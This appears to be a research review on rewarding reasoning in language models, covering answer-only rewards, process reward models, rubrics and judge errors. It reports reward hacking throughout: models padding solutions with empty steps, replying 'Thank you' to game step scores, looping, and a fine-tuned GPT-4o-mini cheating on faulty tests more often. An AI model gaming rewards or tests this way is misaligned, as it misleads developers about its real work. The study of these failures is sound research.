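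For the final test, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one using either the most common answer or a reward model. Human raters then checked the steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each model.

| Training | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
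| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Models trained on right answers were about as accurate as those trained on human solutions, but made more reasoning errors. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure, for example, would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues also give no error rate for the model before training, so their results don't show whether training on right answers improved its reasoning or made it worse.

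Some of the errors were mild. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Yet its scores for individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, and with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. Training with these scores instead of checking final answers directly reduced the share of right answers with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%.

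A reward model can therefore learn something about reasoning from information about final answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be easier in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant could raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### Counting only well-reasoned answers

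Wen and colleagues tested their argument with a measure that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, like the strict version of Pass@N that Mang and colleagues used. If $D$ of a model's $G$ solutions have both a right answer and correct reasoning, the chance that a random $K$ of them include at least one such solution is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

Suppose 4 of 100 solutions have the right answer, but only one of them is well reasoned. With $K = 10$, the model scores 35% if only answers count and 10% if the reasoning must also be sound.

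A model trained on final answers usually beats its starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model often catches up if both get hundreds of attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only increases how often a model produces solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after such training. The starting model caught up when they counted only answers, but on the strict measure the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

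Training made less difference on easier benchmarks, which the starting model could already solve in a few attempts. It made no difference on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike the training questions. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers read only a sample of its judgements on difficult problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) removed easily guessed problems from AIME 2024 and checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. Of the six problems that could be judged, the starting model had at least one valid solution to five, and the trained model to four. So the starting model could sometimes reason soundly on hard problems, although six problems are too few to compare the two models usefully. Even if training only makes existing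 sound solutions more common, it still helps anyone who relies on a single answer.

### Why false positives persist

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Under the formula, progress would stall there because $\alpha - \beta$ is close to zero once both sound and unsound solutions almost always reach the right answer, so both earn nearly the same reward.

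Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found even less improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with answer-only rewards, and its accuracy rose steadily while the share of flawed solutions among its right answers stayed at about 30%. If sound and unsound solutions had each kept reaching right answers at the same rate, that share should have fallen as sound reasoning became more common. The unsound solutions therefore probably became more likely to reach right answers too. The two studies used similar training questions but different models and automatic judges, so it isn't clear why the share fell in only one of them.

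Ding and colleagues also tried treating right answers with flawed reasoning as wrong during training. The model improved more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but eventually did better on AIME 2024. They conclude that these false positives help a weak model find right answers early in training but hold it back once it can produce sound solutions.

An outcome reward can also fail to teach anything. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain decisions by naming the features behind them. The outcome-only reward gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the explanations' true quality went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. A reward based on an exact check of the process raised quality to 0.871.

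Developers can't detect false positives from a rising reward alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that different assumptions about which rewarded responses are truly correct can fit the same training record, so developers can't tell from the record which assumption is right. Someone has to check the solutions separately, as the researchers in these studies did.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

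A model can write valid steps without using them to reach its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer and whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer. If the full reasoning has $T$ tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them. The score is

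$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and equals 0 if they are the same. A model that is already 99% likely to give its answer before writing anything, and stays that way, scores close to 0.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, deletes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model. That model answers once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so vague reasoning that makes sense only alongside the question scores 0.

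Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The table shows roughly how four ways of simplifying 16/64 would score.

| How the model gets 1/4 | Sound reasoning? | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 16 and 64 by 16 to find the answer | Yes | High | High |
| Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 to find the answer | No | High | High |
| Already knows the answer, then writes out the division | Yes | Low | High |
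| Already knows the answer, then writes "simplify the fraction" | No, too incomplete | Low | Low |

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

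They then trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning was 18 points better. So on the first group, the model was learning to solve the puzzles, but its written reasoning contributed little.

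Two changes improved the reasoning. In the first, the researchers chose eight kinds of puzzle on which the model scored near zero. Before using answer-only rewards, they trained the model to imitate solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini. They removed the final answers from these solutions so that the model would learn how to reason about the puzzles instead of what to answer.

| Example solutions | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
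|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of examples. On puzzles about changing a grid of numbers, the model wrote a vague plan before it saw examples and wrote out the grid at each step afterward.

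The second change added either measure to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a version that removed such copies, and scores still improved. The extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on puzzles the model could hardly solve.

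### How both results can be right

Wen and colleagues' proof depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often than unsound reasoning. If a model can reach the answer without using its written reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning succeed equally often, so $\alpha - \beta$ is zero and so are both average advantages. The reward then makes neither kind more likely, and the written reasoning can become vague or irrelevant while accuracy rises. The model Yu and colleagues trained seems to have been able to solve many of their puzzles without its written reasoning. Competition mathematics is different, because small models rarely solve hard problems without writing out their working.

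*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model sees two chains of linked points, with the links listed in no particular order, and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model of fixed size can't always do this in one step, so it has to work through intermediate steps. The researchers prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a very simple model to follow the chain one link at a time, even though wandering back and forth along the right chain would eventually earn the same reward.

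However, this works only if the training questions include enough easy ones, where the starting point is close to the end. Without them, learning becomes impractically slow as the chains get longer. The proof covers a one-layer model much simpler than a real language model, but experiments with Qwen models on mathematics support the pattern.

So an answer-only reward is most likely to teach sound reasoning when the model has to work through the questions to answer them, unsound methods often give wrong answers, and some questions are easy enough for the model to start learning.

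### Removing questions that models can guess

Developers can easily increase the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. The table shows the effect if 20% of solutions are sound and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time.

| Success rate of unsound reasoning | Advantage, sound | Advantage, unsound | False positives among right answers |
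|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as on a yes-or-no question | +0.65 | −0.16 | 69% |
| 30% | +0.97 | −0.24 | 57% |
| 5% | +1.64 | −0.41 | 18% |

Developers can find guessable training questions by having a model answer each one several times without any working. The researchers who checked AIME solutions by hand did this before their comparison. They removed problems that the model got right only occasionally, less than about 5% of the time, and kept those it got right often, which they considered easy enough to solve properly. This left 18 of the 30 problems.

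*FEVO* (2025) describes a finance model whose developers rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones so that the model couldn't earn a reward by guessing an option. They still treated a correct final answer as validating all the reasoning behind it, but flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer even on open-ended questions.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a broader filter for mathematics and science questions. Its developers worried that guessable questions would teach the model to guess in its reasoning instead of deriving the answer. Besides yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, they removed

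- questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix
- questions whose answer is very common across the training set, such as 0, 1 or π
- questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula
- questions whose wording gives away the answer or a short list of candidates.

They also removed questions with missing information, which a model might get right by guessing what was left out. For web searches, they dropped questions that a model could answer without searching. They limited most mathematics and science answers to 200 characters, partly to stop the model from hedging. Examiners also discourage hedging, by making wrong answers cancel right ones.

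Training only on answers that a program or simple judge can check also limits what the model practises. Reflection AI excluded questions that asked for a proof or written explanation, and rewrote some requests for derivations as questions with short answers. For example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a question asking what it is. A model can answer the new version by reciting ½MR², the kind of shortcut the filter is meant to prevent.

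Filters based on guessing also miss unsound methods that involve some working, such as testing three cases and assuming the pattern continues. A training set needs questions where the pattern breaks, so that these methods give wrong answers.

### Can right answers teach bad habits?

Rewarding a right answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, which could affect how a model behaves on other questions. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers tested this with programming tasks. Each task came with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result, so a model could pass them all only by cheating with code that gave the wrong result for that particular input.

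The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checking them with another model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction to cheat. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction during training, it cheated less.

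Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model had to write a program that finds the largest of three numbers, but the faulty test expected the first number. The model wrote that it would return the first number in some cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote correct code. That solution is a false positive, because the reasoning doesn't support the program that followed it. Most of the others had sound enough reasoning but gave the tests unusual attention.

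Another possible explanation is that a model's outputs carry hidden traces of its tendencies, which a copy of the same model can pick up. To check this, the researchers trained other models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. Hidden traces specific to GPT-4o-mini can't explain that, so the visible reasoning probably contributed.

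The experiment doesn't show that ordinary answer-only rewards spread bad habits, because the model learned by imitating examples produced under an instruction to cheat, not through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested only one kind of programming task and say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning caused the change. For mathematics, a closer test would train two copies of a model on right answers to the same questions, one with sound solutions and the other with flawed ones, and compare their reasoning on new questions.

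Azarbal, who ran the programming experiment, later helped reverse the method to encourage good behaviour. The newer version generates solutions under instructions that discourage cheating, then trains the model on them under instructions that tolerate it more. The aim is for the model to behave well even when its instructions let it cheat.

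## Does scoring the steps teach a model sounder reasoning?

A reward for each step could discourage a model from crossing out the 6s in 16/64, even though the result, 1/4, is right. But judging a line of reasoning is much harder than checking whether two numbers match, so developers usually train another model to do it. Training then strengthens whatever earns high scores from that second model, whether or not it is sound reasoning.

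### Building a process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at OpenAI from human judgements. A language model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems line by line. Labellers marked a line positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They stopped at the first negative line. They knew the right answer but didn't see a reference solution, as seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

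The resulting training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had a wrong answer but a high score from the current version of the reward model. Such a solution must contain a step the reward model misjudged, so labelling it is more informative than labelling one that is obviously wrong. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

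Other researchers avoid the cost of human labels. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. But an attempt may succeed by luck, and a step that adds nothing will usually be labelled correct. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a verified chain of logic, insert an error at a chosen step and recompute everything after it. They then check that the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so they know where the first mistake is.

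### Choosing among finished answers

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model by having it choose among finished solutions. A fixed language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. This method clearly beat both taking the most common answer and using a reward model trained only on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for the most common answer and 63.8% for the reward model trained only on final answers.

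Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think their result differed mainly because they collected far more step labels. Their two reward models had also learned from different solutions, so they ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and the large process reward model supplied the labels. Feedback on steps still worked best. Feedback on whole solutions worked better when it came from the large reward model than from a check of the final answer, because the answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

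People often cite these results in favour of rewarding steps, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never changed in response to the scores. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of empty step, the damage is limited when few of the finished solutions contain it, but in reinforcement learning the model writes that step more often with each update. Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% may include some false positives.

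### Sum, product or minimum

Lightman and colleagues compared solutions by multiplying their step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Taking the lowest step score instead gave almost the same result, 77.6%. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally add rewards, which makes a much larger difference than the choice between those two methods.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to any valid or harmless step and 0.1 to crossing out the 6s. The table compares four replies to the 16/64 question.

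| Reply | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Crosses out the 6s | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Crosses out the 6s and adds ten empty steps | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, then 0.9 ten times | 10.9 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Writes only "Thank you" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, the padded solution ranks first, and each further empty step would add another 0.9. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average to limit gaming. The average limits how much padding can raise the score, but padding still raises it from 0.63 to 0.84 by reducing the weight of the mistake. Under the product and the minimum, padding can't make up for a bad step. But a reply that attempts nothing contains no mistakes, so it ties with the sound solution on the minimum and beats it on the product.

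### Padding and empty replies

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of the step scores, and saw it pad its solutions with empty steps. One question asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's first steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These contained no mathematics, but together they scored 4.78, almost as much as the 5 points for a right answer. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a word such as "nothing". They scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but there were enough of them to bring the total to 146. Engineering students do something similar when they fill a page with memorised equations.

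Rewarding right answers alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the summed step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and fell further after that.

Gao and colleagues fixed this with two changes. One subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to 0, so a good step earns nothing and a doubtful one loses marks. The other pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. If $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and the solution has $K$ steps, the total is

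$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

The last step gets no step reward, because the answer check covers it. When the step rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels, so extra steps can't raise the total. With both changes, accuracy was 31.4%, less than a percentage point higher than with answer-only training. Six models showed similar gains in nearly every comparison, but the gains were measured by whether the answers were right, not whether the solutions were sound.

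In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. Under the sum rule, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Three steps that score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9 therefore get credits of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9, so even the wrong step gets positive credit. Under the minimum rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get 0, so the credits become −0.8, −0.8 and 0.

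The comparison of the two rules used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. The reward model gave higher scores to steps that discussed the problem than to steps that tried to solve it, and the language model learned to discuss without solving. With the minimum rule, the model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% after training on answer checks alone. It needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of answer-only training.

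The minimum rule delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The reward model scored each step without seeing what came next, so it gave a high score to a harmless opening even when no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone. In another version, they compared solutions in a way that penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

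Combining step scores with final-answer checks on one problem in ten kept training stable and gave the highest average, 53.3%. This is weak evidence for combining the two rewards, because almost all of the gain comes from one small test, AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, step scores, answer checks and the combination all averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%.

Answer checks can also reinforce bad writing. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check rewarded them, and training collapsed within five updates.

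### The same problem in other tasks

Later work found similar behaviour outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that edits videos with software tools. Its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero partway through training reduced the problem, but the final score on three kinds of task was only 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones learned to repeat the same critique. Verma warns that a web agent rewarded for each step may keep filling in form fields and never submit the form.

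Some developers therefore use step scores only to deduct marks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), on models that work through a command line, penalises repeated commands, deliberate delays and steps that do nothing, but gives no reward for an acceptable step. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 from a solution that goes in circles without reaching the right answer. Such rules remove the reward for padding, but cover only the kinds of padding their designers thought of.

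### A rubric for each problem

A general process reward model has to judge any step of any solution. A rubric makes judging easier by listing what a sound solution to a particular problem must do. Mang and colleagues, who found the miracle steps described earlier, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics target known errors, for example by requiring a check that a divisor isn't zero, but allow any valid method. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores.

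They used this rubric reward to train another model of the same size for 200 steps, with no separate reward for the final answer. They compared it with the answer-only model from their earlier analysis, which had the same starting point and training settings.

The strict measure requires both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the score on this measure rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from roughly 8 to 19 of the 30 problems. The score for correct answers alone rose from about 58% to 84%. So the rubric reward helped the model solve more problems and narrowed the gap between the two measures by about 10 points.

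The kinds of error behind right answers also changed.

| Kind of error | Answer-only training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for mistakes. This is a good trade, since a mistake in a side remark does much less harm than an answer that the preceding steps don't support.

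Mang and colleagues argue that the extra length isn't padding, because longer solutions were less likely to pass Gemini's check. That is weak evidence, since harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. Comparing long and short solutions to the same problem would be more informative.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. That is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because a human check found that Gemini didn't favour the rubric-trained model's solutions. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's skill at mathematics. Mang and colleagues didn't test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, because scoring every step of every solution would have cost too much.

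### Giving each step its own credit

A single rubric score for the whole solution still rewards its good and bad steps equally. Xie and colleagues therefore attach each rubric item to a particular step. GPT-5 wrote the items by comparing its own successful and failed solutions to each problem. Some items reward standard steps, some penalise common errors, and others reward extras such as a second method. During training, a smaller model identifies which items apply to a solution and at which step.

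Xie and colleagues compared this with rubric scores for whole solutions, using a model with 8 billion parameters. For each AIME 2025 problem, they judged the steps in one solution and measured looping in 32 solutions. A solution counted as looping if it repeated its headings or many of its paragraphs, started again from step 1, or contained more than 20 self-correction phrases.

| Training | Right answer, every step correct | Right answer, some step wrong | Looping | Self-correction phrases per solution |
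|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 30 | 0 | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Whole-solution rubric | 10 of 29 | 2 | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric | 14 of 30 | 0 | 26.5% | 14.8 |

Fully sound solutions with right answers rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but with only about 30 problems, this difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in looping from 48.1% to 26.5% is much less likely to be due to chance because it is based on 960 solutions per model.

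The untrained model looped even more than the models trained with either kind of rubric, so neither rubric created the looping. It hardly ever corrected itself, so its loops must have been mostly plain repetition. Training on whole-solution scores, which reward visible checking, produced about 25 self-correction phrases per solution. Step-wise training produced about 15, still far more than before training.

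The step check didn't include a model trained on answers alone, so it can't show whether step-wise rubrics produce sounder solutions than answer-only training. The accuracy tests did include one. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% with DAPO (a refinement of GRPO that rewards only answers), 69.0% with whole-solution rubrics and 72.5% with step-wise rubrics. On one olympiad benchmark, the step-wise version's lead over whole-solution rubrics grew from 0.7 points on the easiest fifth of problems to 13.4 on the hardest fifth.

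### Keeping the rubric apart from the answer

Suppose a group has four solutions, the first two right and the last two wrong. The fourth earns 2 rubric points for repeatedly checking its work, and the others earn none. If a right answer is worth 1 point and training adds the two rewards, the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 2. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0, 0, −1.41 and +1.41. Training therefore doesn't reinforce either right solution, and it makes every token of the fourth more likely even though its answer is wrong.

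Xie and colleagues avoid this by calculating the two parts separately. Apart from a small reward for formatting, the advantage of each token is

$$\frac{C - \text{mean}(C)}{\text{std}(C)} + d_k,$$

where $C$ again stands for a correct answer and $d_k$ is the rubric term for step $k$, which contains the token. In the example, the answer part is +1, +1, −1 and −1, however many rubric points any solution collects.

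The rubric term compares a step with the same-numbered step in the other solutions, measured in standard deviations. If only one solution has a rubric item at that step, the term is 0. A solution therefore can't gain by adding steps at the end that no other solution has.

This limits gaming but doesn't rule it out. If all four solutions have a rubric item at the step where the fourth earns its points, the rubric term there is +1.73. Adding the −1 for the wrong answer gives +0.73, so training still encourages that step. The rest of the solution stays at −1 unless other steps also earn points. Xie and colleagues' claim that no solution can inflate its advantage by gaming the rubric is therefore too strong.

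Combining the two parts also made little difference to accuracy, lowering the average from 72.5% to 72.1%. Removing the comparison between solutions lowered the average to 56.8%, and the model began to write single-step solutions. Using only the items that penalise common errors gave 72.0%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on rewarding good behaviour.

### Right answers with worse reasoning

Step rewards can improve accuracy while making reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures of this reward and an outcome reward.

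The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and the share of valid reasoning on a sample of 45. Reasoning counted as valid if it had no contradictions or unsupported jumps. The last column shows how much the number of steps differed from the number in the reference solution.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
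| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

The process-only model got the most answers right, but its reasoning was the least valid. According to the paper's abstract, process rewards gave higher step validity than outcome rewards, but these figures show the opposite. The process-only model wrote longer solutions, which sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Matching individual numbers doesn't show that one step follows from another, so a model can earn this reward with correct calculations that don't form an argument.

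The process reward also contained information about the answer, since the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives it. The advantage in accuracy may therefore come from extra clues about the right numbers. Adding a little outcome reward was associated with much better reasoning here, although one tiny model's answers to 45 questions can't establish a general rule. More outcome reward wasn't always better, since a mixture of 90% outcome reward and 10% process reward reached only 49.3% accuracy, below outcome-only training.

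### Steps that a program can prove

In formal logic, a program can check a proof without another model judging it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or impossible to settle from given facts. In three separate sections, the model tries to prove the statement, tries to prove its opposite, and explains why neither proof may be possible. The proof checker Lean tests the two proofs, and each section gets its own reward, in addition to the reward for the final answer.

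Chen and colleagues then changed where these section rewards went. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,700 questions.

| Where the section rewards went | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No section rewards | 92.7% |
| The section that earned them | 93.7% |
| The whole response | 90.8% |
| A random passage of the same length | 86.9% |
| The two proof sections, swapped | 72.8% |

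Placing rewards correctly added about one point, while spreading them over the whole response hurt performance. This supports Xie and colleagues' decision to credit each step separately. But the gain is small enough to be due to chance, and even training with random rewards raised the score from 90.0% to 91.9%. The full system reached 96.5% because it could also use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs when answering the test questions.

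Lean can reject an invalid proof however convincing it looks, so a model can't earn the proof reward by padding. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, and it doesn't check the section on why neither proof is possible. The table also doesn't show how often the reasoning in all three sections was sound, because it counts only right answers.

Most subjects have no proof checker. For questions answered from documents, *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence of an answer for whether it matches the documents and whether it is true. In the paper's example, a document gives 1949 as the year *1984* was published, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. The answer relies on an accurate source but is wrong, because he wrote the novel in 1948. Training with these scores improved correctness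 by up to 30.3%.

### Submitted solutions and private working

Many models now write private working before they submit a solution, and a grader can score either or both. Xie and colleagues used models with the separate thinking stage switched off, and Mang and colleagues scored the solution their model presented as its answer. Their results support grading the reasoning in a submitted solution, but don't show what happens when graders also reward private working.

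The argument for grading a model's private working is that it may contain the important mistakes. A model could guess an answer and then write a tidy derivation that hides the guess. Lightman and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding reasoning people endorse makes a model's reasoning easier to understand. They also argue that this is safer than relying on results, because a model may learn to get good results in unwanted ways. Feedback on private working could also show where a long attempt went wrong.

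However, grading private working can lead a model to write it for the grader, which makes it less useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer. It can also discourage useful exploration. People solving hard problems often try an idea, find that it fails and go back, and a grader who penalises every wrong step would penalise this too. Cheng and colleagues note that backtracking and checking can improve a model's reasoning, although rewarding them can lead to the loops that Xie and colleagues measured.

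Grading only the submitted solution leaves the model free to explore, much as examiners let students try ideas on scrap paper. It can't detect when the model guesses an answer first and then finds a valid derivation for it. But unlike a bare guess, the derivation still gives a reader a reason to accept the answer.

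## What happens when the grader of reasoning makes mistakes?

A gated reward gives credit for a right answer only if a judge, usually another model, also accepts the reasoning. The judge will sometimes accept unsound reasoning and sometimes reject sound reasoning. Rejecting sound reasoning can do so much harm that training would go better without the judge.

Take the earlier example in which 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 30% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers with sound reasoning and a share $b$ of those with unsound reasoning. Sound solutions then earn the reward with probability $0.9a$ and unsound ones with probability $0.3b$. In GRPO, the gap between their average advantages is

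$$\frac{0.9a - 0.3b}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}, \qquad \mu = 0.2 \times 0.9a + 0.8 \times 0.3b.$$

A larger gap means training favours sound reasoning more strongly. The table gives the gap for an answer-only reward and for two judges that both accept 30% of right answers reached by unsound reasoning. It shows these gaps for different rates at which unsound reasoning gets the right answer.

| Success rate of unsound reasoning | Answer only | Judge accepts 80% of sound work | Judge accepts 60% of sound work |
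|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 1.94 | 1.62 |

In the middle row, the first judge raises the gap from 1.22 to 1.53, and the second lowers it to 1.17. The second judge still cuts false positives from 57% to 40% of rewarded solutions, but it removes so much reward from sound solutions that training favours them less than before. In the bottom row, where lucky answers are rare, even the better judge does harm. A judge is therefore most useful on questions that a model can easily get right by luck.

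*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and uses a simpler measure, $J$, which here is the share of sound solutions that earn the reward minus the share of unsound ones that do. In the middle row, answer-only scoring has a $J$ of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60. The better judge raises it only to 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63, and the stricter one lowers it to 0.45. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the gap equals $J$, so even the better judge would hardly help.

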